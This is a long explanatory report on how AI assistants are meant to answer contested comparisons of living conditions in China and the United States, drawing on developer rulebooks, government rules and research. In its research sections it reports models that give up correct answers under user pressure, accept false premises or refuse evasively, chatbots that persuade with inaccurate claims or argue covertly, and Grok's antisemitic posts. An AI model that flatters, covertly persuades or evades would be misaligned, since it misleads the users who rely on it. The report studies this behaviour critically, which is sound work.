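Developers decide in post-training which answers to reward, and some publish the standards they apply. Governments add their own requirements. The United States sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy, and China regulates chatbots that serve the public on the mainland.

The question "Is the kill line real?" is hard to answer under all of these rules, because it mixes facts about American poverty with a judgement about capitalism. Homelessness and medical debt are common in the United States. But the original video relied on anecdotes for its stronger claim that a single misfortune can leave people permanently homeless.

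### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company trains them to follow it. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in conversation. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can change many of the other rules, and users can switch off some defaults by asking. Even hints from the context can override "guidelines".

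The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) made objectivity a default that developers and users could change. The model had to rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions, and give context without taking a stance on most moral questions. When people disagreed, it had to give each view space in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support conflict in the case of the kill line, which is popular in China but poorly supported.

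Three other rules from 2025 apply more clearly:

- **Agreeing with users.** The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user words the question. "Is the kill line real?" and "The kill line shows what capitalism does to people, doesn't it?" should therefore get the same facts.
- **Leaving things out.** Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying. An answer that gave the record homelessness figure but hid the weakness of the video's evidence would break this rule.
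- **Uncertainty.** OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first and a confident wrong one last, with no answer in the middle. For doubtful numbers, the model should use round figures or ranges. It should normally express doubt in ordinary words, not percentages, although readers often misjudge how much doubt such words convey.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also removed the chapter heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered the rules on objectivity and sycophancy. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy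 and practice.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can now take sides when asked, and should otherwise approach questions objectively. This is the clearest change on objectivity. The 2025 rulebook already let the model argue for any position on request, but in its example of a user who insisted that the model pick a side, the model flipped an imaginary coin. A user who asks which country the model would rather live in may now get a more serious reply.

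Uncertainty has become more prominent in OpenAI's Model Spec. It was the subject of a guideline in 2025, and the new definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). As before, the model should not tell people what they seem to want to hear.

OpenAI also added rules about memory. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new text with the August 2026 version. The model must now distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. Someone who has asked ten questions about American poverty has shown an interest in the subject, but hasn't said that China is better. Under another new rule, the model should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A pupil who needs the number of homeless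 Americans for an essay should get the number without a long warning about Chinese propaganda.

These rules have two practical limits. First, a developer can replace the objective default with a partisan one, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that the end user might not know. A nationalist news app could therefore have instructed an OpenAI model to defend the kill line, subject to OpenAI's separate rules against deception. In ChatGPT itself, the company ruled out third-party customisation that would bias answers this way. Second, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

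### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies ask their assistants to handle questions about living conditions in much the same way.

Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, to share relevant information by default, and to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and warns against deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. "The kill line is a complex issue on which people hold many views" would be a poor reply by this standard, because it avoids a question that evidence can partly answer. Claude may decline to answer, but it should do so openly.

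On politically divisive subjects, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing views. Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions, and generally not volunteer its own opinions. If a user asks for its opinion, it can decline while acknowledging that it has one. But Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even if the user dislikes it.

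Claude should therefore say which parts of the kill-line story are supported by evidence and which aren't. It normally wouldn't add that capitalism is cruel or that Chinese socialism is worse. If the user asked which system it thinks is better, Claude would be more likely to decline than a model following OpenAI's new text would be.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must meet two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires them to answer truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally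 build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. Under the order, a vendor whose contract ends because it broke these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

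A federal employee who asks about the kill line should get an accurate answer that includes the record homelessness. The order doesn't require a model to flatter the United States. It is less clear about what would count as ideology. Its examples come from American disputes about race and gender, so they don't help an agency decide whether blaming capitalism for homelessness is a partisan judgement or an ordinary economic argument.

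The exception for judgements that users can see also means that a model with an openly stated lean towards one country could meet the neutrality condition more easily than one with a weaker lean that its developer built in and hid. The model with the open lean would still have to be truthful.

### China's generative AI rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires those services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism and integrity. It also bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the country's image.

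The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination on several grounds, including country, and to make answers more accurate and reliable. Under these rules, a Chinese chatbot shouldn't repeat an invented story about American corpses. But the ban on damaging the country's image protects only China, so a harsh answer about the American "kill line" carries little legal risk for a Chinese company, especially when state media are promoting the phrase.

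The risk changes if the user then asks whether China has a kill line too. An accurate answer might mention rural pensions, employers who reject people over 35, and families ruined by medical bills. A regulator could treat that answer as damaging to the country's image, and Weibo has already restricted posts that made the comparison. The company then has to choose between the accuracy requirement and the ban.

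In 2024, a Chinese standards committee published technical requirements that cover which questions a model should refuse. A provider must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, image and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

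Because of the limit on refusals, a company can't meet the requirements by making its model refuse to discuss China. This may be one reason newer Qwen models refuse less often but repeat the official account more often, though nobody has tested this. The Measures don't bind an American company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in the United States, but the model may still answer as its original developer trained it to.

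### Where the rules agree and conflict

The differences are easier to see when a user asks about both countries:

| Text | Who must follow it | Is the American kill line real? | Does China have one too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models, unless a developer or user changes the default | Give the same facts whatever the user believes | Same standard |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models | State clear evidence plainly and don't volunteer a political verdict | Same standard |
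| US order | Models that federal agencies buy | Be truthful, admit uncertainty and add no hidden partisan judgement | Same standard |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services in mainland China | Be accurate | Be accurate, but don't damage China's image |

All four ask for accuracy, which rules out invented figures, but none explains how to compare two countries. An assistant following any of them would still have to choose between the market exchange rate and purchasing power parity, or decide whether a migrant worker in a crowded dormitory counts as homeless.

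The sharpest conflict is between China's image rule and OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits. In the 2025 version of its rule, OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda" and cited evasive answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests as examples of violations. A company can't fully obey both rules with one set of answers. It could train a separate model for each market, but then Chinese and American users would get different facts about the same country.

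A model that follows the Chinese rules could also fail the American order. If its developer had intentionally trained it to protect China's image and users couldn't see this, a federal agency would have grounds to reject it. The American government has shown less interest in whether American models repeat its own talking points. The AI plan that the White House published on the day of the order called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, but it didn't call for similar tests of American models.

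### Can an assistant be neutral?

These texts use words such as "objective", "even-handed" and "neutral" as if an assistant could be all of these things. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that it can't be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. Even to answer a question about the kill line correctly, an assistant has to choose which figure to start with. "More than 771,000 Americans were homeless in 2024" sounds more alarming than "about one American in 440 was homeless", though both are based on the same count.

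Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it. For example, an assistant can refuse to answer, present several reasonable views, or be open about its slant. A society can also have many assistants with different leanings. Each method has a drawback. Refusing avoids taking sides but tells the user nothing, and a variety of assistants is little help to someone who can use only those that a single government permits.

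Developers could use this argument to dismiss complaints about their own model's slant, on the grounds that every model has one. But the size of the slant matters. In the dual-framing audit, Mistral's model came much closer to neutral than Qwen, though neither was perfectly neutral. And some statements need no political balance, such as the number of people officials counted in shelters and on the street.

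*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. The test doesn't require a perfectly neutral observer. Stray argues that accuracy alone isn't enough, because a speaker can deceive people using only true facts.

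Suppose that 80 per cent of people who believe in the kill line call an answer fair, but only 40 per cent of sceptics do. A second answer is called fair by 60 per cent of each group. The average is the same, but the second answer does better on Stray's test. A third answer that 70 per cent of each group called fair would do better still.

The test is stricter than taking a midpoint between opposing views, because people can approve of how an answer describes their view even when it says the evidence is against them. But some would probably rate the answer lower for disagreeing. In comparisons between countries, Chinese users' sense of which perspectives a fair answer should include may also partly reflect what censors left online, so requiring equal approval could build censorship into the standard.

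### Plain conclusions or the user's own judgement?

Some people think assistants should put neutrality second and state well-supported conclusions plainly. An assistant that holds back a conclusion still influences the user, who may keep a false belief or assume that the evidence is evenly split. Someone who believes that every American who loses a job becomes permanently homeless needs to hear that this is wrong. A balanced summary of Chinese and American opinions would hide the most useful part of the answer. Huang's experiments suggest that people can accept such corrections, at least in the short term.

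It is hard to decide what counts as well supported. In July 2025, the published instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were "well substantiated". Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. It may not have been the only cause, but it relied on Grok to assess evidence, which Grok did badly. Good sources can also be wrong, as the World Bank was about the size of China's economy until it revised its estimate in 2007.

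This supports calibrating answers more than withholding them. An assistant can be confident about which country has the higher typical income and less confident about the size of the gap.

One argument for leaving judgement to the user is that a popular assistant that favours one country could push hundreds of millions of people in the same direction, while a newspaper columnist with the same preference is one voice among many. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy" and wrote that an assistant should help humanity, "not shape it". Statistics also can't determine how much a user should value income relative to security or freedom.

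In a passage of the new version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, without treating its prediction as the user's decision. For a user who admires China's system, this means supplying the facts that the kill-line videos left out and then accepting that the user may still prefer China.

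Deference has a weakness too, because an assistant can use it to avoid awkward facts. "It depends on your values" is a reasonable reply to "Which system is better?" but not to "Do most Americans who lose their jobs become homeless?" It also doesn't help a user who has already stated her priorities. If the nurse says she cares most about short shifts and good pay, the assistant can tell her which job fits better without imposing its own preference.

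An assistant can both state conclusions plainly and leave judgement to the user when a question divides neatly into facts and values, but many questions don't. The claim "The American safety net is too weak" depends on how many people it fails, which researchers can measure, and on how many failures a rich country should tolerate, which is a value judgement. An economist might call the claim a conclusion from evidence, while a politician might call it an ideology. OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government all leave the assistant to decide which it is. Mowshowitz makes the related complaint that many of the examples added to the new Model Spec have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

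## What should a good answer contain?

The developers' and governments' rules do not specify how to compare two countries. The following procedure for questions such as "Are ordinary people better off in China or in the United States?" combines evidence on wages, healthcare and language models. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Split the question into claims that evidence can check.
2. Choose the measures before looking at which country wins.
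3. Look up both countries in the same source and for the same year.
4. State what holds on every measure.
5. Name the measure on which the ranking flips.
6. Give a level of confidence for each claim.
7. Leave the final weighing of values to the user, but explain what follows from each weighting.

### Choosing what to compare

"Better off" can refer to income, working hours, medical care, safety or security against ruin. The kill-line argument combines some of these with a verdict on two political systems, so the assistant has to separate the claims before checking any of them.

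The assistant should choose its measures before it sees the results, because choosing afterwards would let it support either side. In healthcare, for example, it could cite only insurance coverage to an admirer of China, or only out-of-pocket costs to a critic. To guard against this, it can swap the countries' names and check whether the same measures still seem right. Names alone can affect a model's judgement. Chupilkin found that the same customs policy scored lower when China or Russia was named as a supporter.

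Choosing which measures to report is political. A socialist might start with job security and a libertarian with disposable income, and no statistical rule can decide between them. But the assistant can include measures that each side would choose and tell the user what it left out. The economists who measured Soviet consumption similarly gave results at both dollar and rouble prices, so readers could see how much the choice of prices affected the results. Other choices are mistakes whatever the user's politics, such as comparing an American mean with a Chinese median.

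### Ranking the countries

Taking figures from one source and one year prevents errors such as the false American lead in life expectancy, which comes from mixing years. No common source has wage data this recent, so the assistant has to use national statistics and mention any difference in definitions that could change the result.

The answer should start with whatever holds on every measure, in this case the typical American's higher income, because the user can rely on it without studying the definitions. The assistant should then name any measure that reverses a ranking, because these reversals often explain why honest people disagree, as they did on Xiaohongshu.

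The answer should give the size of each gap as well as its direction. China's lead in insurance coverage is small, while the American lead in typical income is large, so treating them as equal would create false balance. The assistant also shouldn't search for a measure that reverses the result where none exists. No measure in the official data puts typical Chinese incomes ahead, so it can simply report the American lead.

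### Confidence and priorities

The assistant can be certain that typical incomes are higher in America, give a range for the ratio, and admit that it doesn't know where patients wait longer, rather than warn that all international comparisons are complex. This answers the complaint that careful assistants hedge too much. Most claims in a good answer need no hedge, and a range such as "two and a half to three and a half times" is more informative than "significantly more".

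For the final step, the assistant can show which country each priority favours:

| If someone cares most about | The evidence favours | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Spending power | United States | Firmly, though the size of the gap is uncertain |
| Shorter working hours | United States | Fairly firmly, though the American average includes part-timers |
| Having health insurance | China | Firmly, but the gap is small |
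| Surviving a treatable illness | United States | Fairly firmly, on figures from 2019 |
| A long life | Neither | Official figures for 2024 are level |
| Safety from murder | China | Fairly firmly, on figures more than ten years old |
| Fast improvement | China | Firmly in percentage terms |
| Security against financial ruin | Unclear | The available figures don't settle it |
| Freedom to criticise the government | United States | Firmly |

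If the user has already named a priority, the assistant should give the verdict that follows from it.

### One answer for three people

The admirer of China's system, the hostile American and the nurse should all get this paragraph:

> The typical American's income is about three times the typical Chinese person's after adjusting for China's lower prices, and probably between two and a half and three and a half times. Chinese employees work longer hours. A slightly larger share of people in China have health insurance, but patients there pay a larger share of the costs themselves, and in 2019 Americans were less likely to die of treatable illnesses. Life expectancy is 79 in both countries. China has a much lower murder rate, and its incomes are rising faster in percentage terms. I can't say which country better protects families from financial ruin. Americans are much freer to criticise their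 government, if you count that as part of being better off.

The admirer, who has spent a week watching kill-line videos, also gets this:

> The videos are wrong to suggest that one illness or lost job usually puts an American on the street. About 100 million people in the US have medical debt, and officials counted 771,000 homeless people in 2024, so fewer than one in a hundred people with medical debt could have been homeless at the time. But homelessness there is a serious problem, and the 2024 count was a record. Serious illness can also ruin a family in China.

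The American, who expects to hear about censorship and sweatshops, gets this instead:

> Censorship in China is real. In January 2026, for example, Weibo restricted discussions of whether China has its own "kill line." Employees of Chinese enterprises work nearly 49 hours a week on average, though that figure doesn't measure how many workplaces are sweatshops. Life has also improved a great deal. Between 1990 and 2019, China gained 35 points on a 100-point index of how well healthcare prevents deaths. That was about four times the American gain, though China started much lower.

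For the nurse, the details of the job matter more than national averages:

> Health and social services staff in Chinese cities earned an average of about 146,000 yuan in 2025 in the "non-private" sector, which includes public hospitals, and about 76,000 in private organisations. Both figures include doctors, so nurses probably earn less. Which two cities are you considering, and where did you qualify? I can then look up nurses' pay, typical shifts and whether your licence is valid.

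| Stays identical | May differ |
|---|---|
| Figures, years and definitions | Which mistaken belief the answer corrects |
| Which country is ahead on each measure | Which examples it gives |
| How sure the assistant is | Details about the user's job, city or health |
| What the evidence leaves open | Length, language and tone |

If the admirer and the American compared the answers they received, they would find different examples but no contradictions. The assistant would give each of them the other's extra facts if asked.

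### Do political freedoms belong in the answer?

The shared paragraph includes a sentence about political freedom, which some users will find irrelevant if they asked only about wages and hospitals. An assistant that raises censorship whenever China comes up resembles the Chinese models that insert Beijing's position on Taiwan into answers about food. But freedom to complain affects ordinary life, because a worker with unpaid wages or a patient at a bad hospital may need to publish the facts to get help.

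The wording of the question is the best guide to what the answer should include. An answer to "Where is life better?" should mention censorship. "Better off" is less clear, so the shared paragraph mentions freedom once, at the end, and lets the user decide whether it counts. An answer to "Where do nurses earn more?" should mention censorship only if it affects how far anyone can check the figures. The assistant should apply the same rule to the United States, where the president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report.

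A good answer should report political freedom separately from measures such as income and life expectancy. Combining them in one index would hide a value judgement in the weights, and the user couldn't remove it.

### Why a longer answer can be worse

An assistant can follow all seven steps and still give the short answer many users want, because the steps describe what it does before it writes, and most of that work can stay out of the reply. Research on persuasion also supports keeping the reply short.

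In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the minds of almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The most effective was providing facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

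Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since a Llama model told to make information up became less accurate but no more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared newer models with people, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive. They wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54 and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received coaching. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether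 the people being persuaded felt that the other side had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

A long comparison of two countries can therefore convince a user through sheer quantity, and the user is unlikely to notice the mistakes in it. The chance of at least one mistake also rises quickly with length. If each claim is 90 per cent likely to be right and the errors are independent, then:

Chance that 8 claims are all right = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

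Chance that 37 claims are all right = 0.9³⁷ ≈ 2%

Newer models may make even more checkable claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instruction as the Science experiments and counted 2.0 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the earlier rate. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though the study didn't test this directly. It also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive. If a user asks only for the case in favour of China, the assistant can write it but should label it as one side of an argument.

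A good answer needs more than accuracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may explain part of that rise, but the result fits the idea that a selection of mostly true claims can mislead people. An assistant should therefore choose its measures in advance and name the one that reverses the countries' ranking.

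These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in everyday use, because the models were instructed to persuade and the participants had agreed to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a general-purpose chatbot quietly argued against people's opinions of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason for the small effect was that 40 per cent of the people given the persuasive chatbot never discussed basic income with it.

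Someone who asks which of two countries is better off has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't need to find a way to bring it up. The assistant's influence may not last, however. In the experiment with the debaters, the models' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

For a user who wants the short version, two sentences are enough:

> The typical American can afford about three times as much as the typical Chinese person. Life expectancy is the same in both countries, and which has better healthcare depends on the measure. China has a lower murder rate and faster-growing incomes, so someone who cares most about safety or progress could still prefer it.

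This answer keeps the main result and the reasons someone might disagree with the conclusion. It leaves out working hours, political freedom and the range around "three times", all of which the assistant can add if the user asks. An even shorter answer, such as "the United States", would be fine for "Where are incomes higher?" but not for this question.

### Questions that assume something false

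Users often put a claim inside the question, such as "Why does losing a job make Americans homeless for good?" Models can accept a loaded premise like this even when they have the right information. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with German parties' positions. When asked directly whether a party held a position, GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time. When a question wrongly assumed that a party held a position, for example by asking whether voters resented it, GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41 per cent of its answers, rejected it in 38 per cent and was unclear in the rest. It was asked about each fact six times directly and three times with a false premise. Among the facts it got right all six times, it rejected the false premise all three times for only 53 per cent.

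Current assistants are probably better at this, since the chatbots in NPR's test debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. But readers also have to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models with requests for study material that contained a false statement. The models objected to the statement in 65 per cent of their answers, but the objection was usually only two or three lines long, in answers that averaged 47 lines. Many answers also praised the statement or partly confirmed it.

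The researchers then showed some of these answers to 300 people and asked how accurate the false statement was. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably changed people's minds. Even then, people rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time, compared with 29 per cent of the time after an indirect correction. Among Chinese speakers, the only kind of answer with a significant effect began with some agreement and then corrected the statement indirectly. If the groups were of equal size, only about 25 people saw each kind of answer in each language. The Chinese speakers were also more highly educated. The result is a reason to test wording in each language, but not to give Chinese users vaguer facts.

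An assistant writing in English should therefore put the correction first and make it plain:

> It usually doesn't. Most Americans who lose a job keep their homes, although a record number of people were homeless in 2024.

If the premise is disputed but not false, the assistant should point it out and answer the rest of the question. If asked "Why does China look after its workers better?", it could explain that the comparison depends on what "look after" includes, then compare hours, pay and insurance.

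### True stories and changes of subject

Anecdotes need different treatment because they can be true and still mislead. The TikTok user with 20 dollars left may have described her situation accurately, and the programmer Gao Guanghui did collapse after working late. But these stories can't show how many Americans are that poor or how many Chinese employees die after overwork. An assistant should accept the story and then give the rate, or say that nobody has measured it. It should do this for both countries, without treating American stories as typical and Chinese ones as exceptions.

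A single story can disprove a claim that something never happens. One Chinese family ruined by medical bills disproves "illness can't ruin a family in China", but it doesn't show that such ruin is more common there than in America.

Another way to mislead is to answer criticism of one country by pointing to the faults of the other. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this whataboutism when the reply doesn't address the original point. It describes a study in which a state accused of wrongdoing pointed to similar past behaviour by the United States. The reply reduced both criticism of that state and support for American action against it, and it worked better when the American misdeeds were recent.

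Mentioning the other country is sometimes appropriate. *Paying Attention to Deflections* (2024), a study of online comments, notes that the same words can be whataboutism in one discussion and a fair reply in another. If a user asks whether rural pensions in China are often only $20 or $30 a month, the assistant should confirm it and not bring up homelessness in Los Angeles. If the user argues that poverty proves one system worse than the other, poverty in both countries is relevant. If the user changes the subject from Chinese pensions to American homelessness, the assistant can acknowledge the new point and explain that it doesn't alter the first one.

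### When the user disagrees

Suppose the admirer reads the shared paragraph and replies that it is Western propaganda, because ordinary Chinese people obviously live better. The reply contains no new evidence, but it might still change the assistant's answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on factual questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 17 to 74 per cent of their correct answers. They corrected 54 to 64 per cent of their wrong answers when a user supplied a useful reference note, but the same note was less effective when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

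Assistants should not avoid sycophancy by becoming stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how larger models respond when a user or a more credible source, such as a textbook, suggests a different answer. Half of the suggestions were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. It adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5, and the credible source's answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5.

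Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a message should change an answer:

Odds after = odds before × (chance of the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that typical incomes are higher in America than in China. A user who is a committed admirer of China might object 80 per cent of the time if this claim is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false, so an objection lowers the odds only to 88 to 1. Now suppose statisticians publish a large revision in China's favour. If the chance of such a revision is 1 per cent when the claim is true and 50 per cent when it is false, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. These probabilities are invented, but the revision is much stronger evidence than the objection because the user would probably object either way.

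A good reply to the admirer would be:

> My answer is the same, because you haven't given me a reason to change the figures. The Chinese income figure comes from China's own statistics bureau, and it would have to be nearly three times higher to match the American one. If you have a different source, I'll compare the two. You may have other good reasons to prefer China.

The reply doesn't apologise for the original claim or repeat the whole comparison. The assistant can also put the user's claim beside its own and compare the evidence as if strangers had written both. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests this could help. It found that models often gave in when a user challenged them in conversation, but frequently picked the right answer when given both answers side by side.

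A real counterexample calls for a different response. Suppose that the assistant has written, a little carelessly, that Americans earn more than Chinese people. The user replies with official figures for software workers in China's non-private sector, who average 248,752 yuan a year. The assistant should check the number and concede the point:

> You're right, and my statement was too broad. After adjusting for prices, that is about $71,000, more than the $65,200 the average American employee earns. But American software workers earn far more than that average, so the figure doesn't show that the same job pays better in China. The typical income is still higher in America.

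The counterexample changes how widely the claim applies, but not which country has the higher typical income. A better estimate of Chinese prices could change the ratio from three, and a reliable household survey showing much higher Chinese incomes could reverse the ranking. The assistant should tell the user which claim has changed, so that conceding one point doesn't look like abandoning the rest.

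## How can an assistant be trained and tested for this?

Nobody appears to have trained an assistant specifically to compare living conditions in rival countries. Researchers have tried remedies for parts of the problem, mostly on exam questions or American politics:

| Remedy | What it changes | Subjects of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text before the user's question | Disputed history between countries; American politics |
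| Retrieval, alone or with self-review | The evidence the model can see | National statistics; United Nations votes |
| Examples with irrelevant opinions | The model | General tasks |
| Consistency training | The model | Exam questions |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | The model | General knowledge and mathematics |
| Training against a political lean | The model | American politics |

### Instructions and evidence

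Instructions are easy to add because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but they seem to achieve little. In a test by Salnikov and colleagues, asking models for an unbiased answer barely changed which country's view of history they chose.

A longer instruction had mixed results in a test on American politics. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the guidance on even-handedness that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website. They made matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. Claude's score for treating both sides in the same tone rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. Caveats lower the helpfulness score when the user has asked for one side of an argument, so some of the fall may reflect caution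 that Anthropic wanted. On questions about countries, though, the same caution could lead an assistant to say "it depends" when there is a clear answer about incomes.

Moayeri and colleagues found that searching the internet nearly halved one model's errors on national statistics. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of retrieval and self-review on national bias. Four models played the representatives of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and voted on 66 draft resolutions that had failed between 2013 and 2024. The researchers compared these votes with the real ones. When GPT-4o mini played China, it voted against about 46 of the drafts, while China had opposed 12.

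For each draft, the remedy found similar past resolutions and had the model cast practice votes. The model then compared its choices with the country's real votes, read the speeches explaining them, and wrote down what it had got wrong. These notes went into the prompt for the final vote. The table shows how closely the models' votes matched the real ones before and after the remedy, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

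| Model | US | UK | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60 → 59 | 43 → 60 | 49 → 52 | 41 → 59 | 28 → 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 → 56 | 41 → 47 | 49 → 48 | 72 → 54 | 50 → 52 |
| Mistral Small | 44 → 40 | 51 → 46 | 56 → 48 | 44 → 37 | 38 → 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48 → 47 | 50 → 50 | 52 → 48 | 60 → 58 | 59 → 52 |

GPT-4o mini improved greatly with the remedy, while Mistral and Qwen mostly got worse. Choi and colleagues suspect that the long prompts confused the weaker models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored between 59 and 73 without the remedy. It outscored the improved GPT-4o mini on every country except Britain, where it was one point behind.

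Predicting a diplomat's vote is different from describing a country's hospitals, so these effects may differ in size here. But if long prompts caused the failures, an assistant comparing wages should retrieve only each figure, its definition and its year, rather than the whole document.

### Teaching a model to ignore the user's politics

One way to reduce sycophancy is to train on examples in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the correct answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jerry Wei and colleagues did this with synthetic data. For questions about countries, a developer could put the claim that a larger share of people have health insurance in China than in the United States after "I admire China's system" in one example and "I can't stand China's system" in another. The correct answer is "true" in both.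 If the training set also includes false claims, paired equally often with each opinion, a model can't improve its score by agreeing with the user.

This method needs correct answers, which official statistics can supply for many claims. A developer can do without them by using *consistency training*, which means asking the model a question without any cue, saving its answer, then adding a cue and training the model to give the saved answer anyway. Irpan and colleagues tested this on exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong option. The share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion rose from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and rose only from 86.0 to 89.2 per cent.

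The saved answers should come from the model being trained. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on ordinary exam questions dropped from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. But a model's own answers can be wrong. If a saved answer gives the wrong figure for China's median income, consistency training will teach the model to give that figure to everyone.

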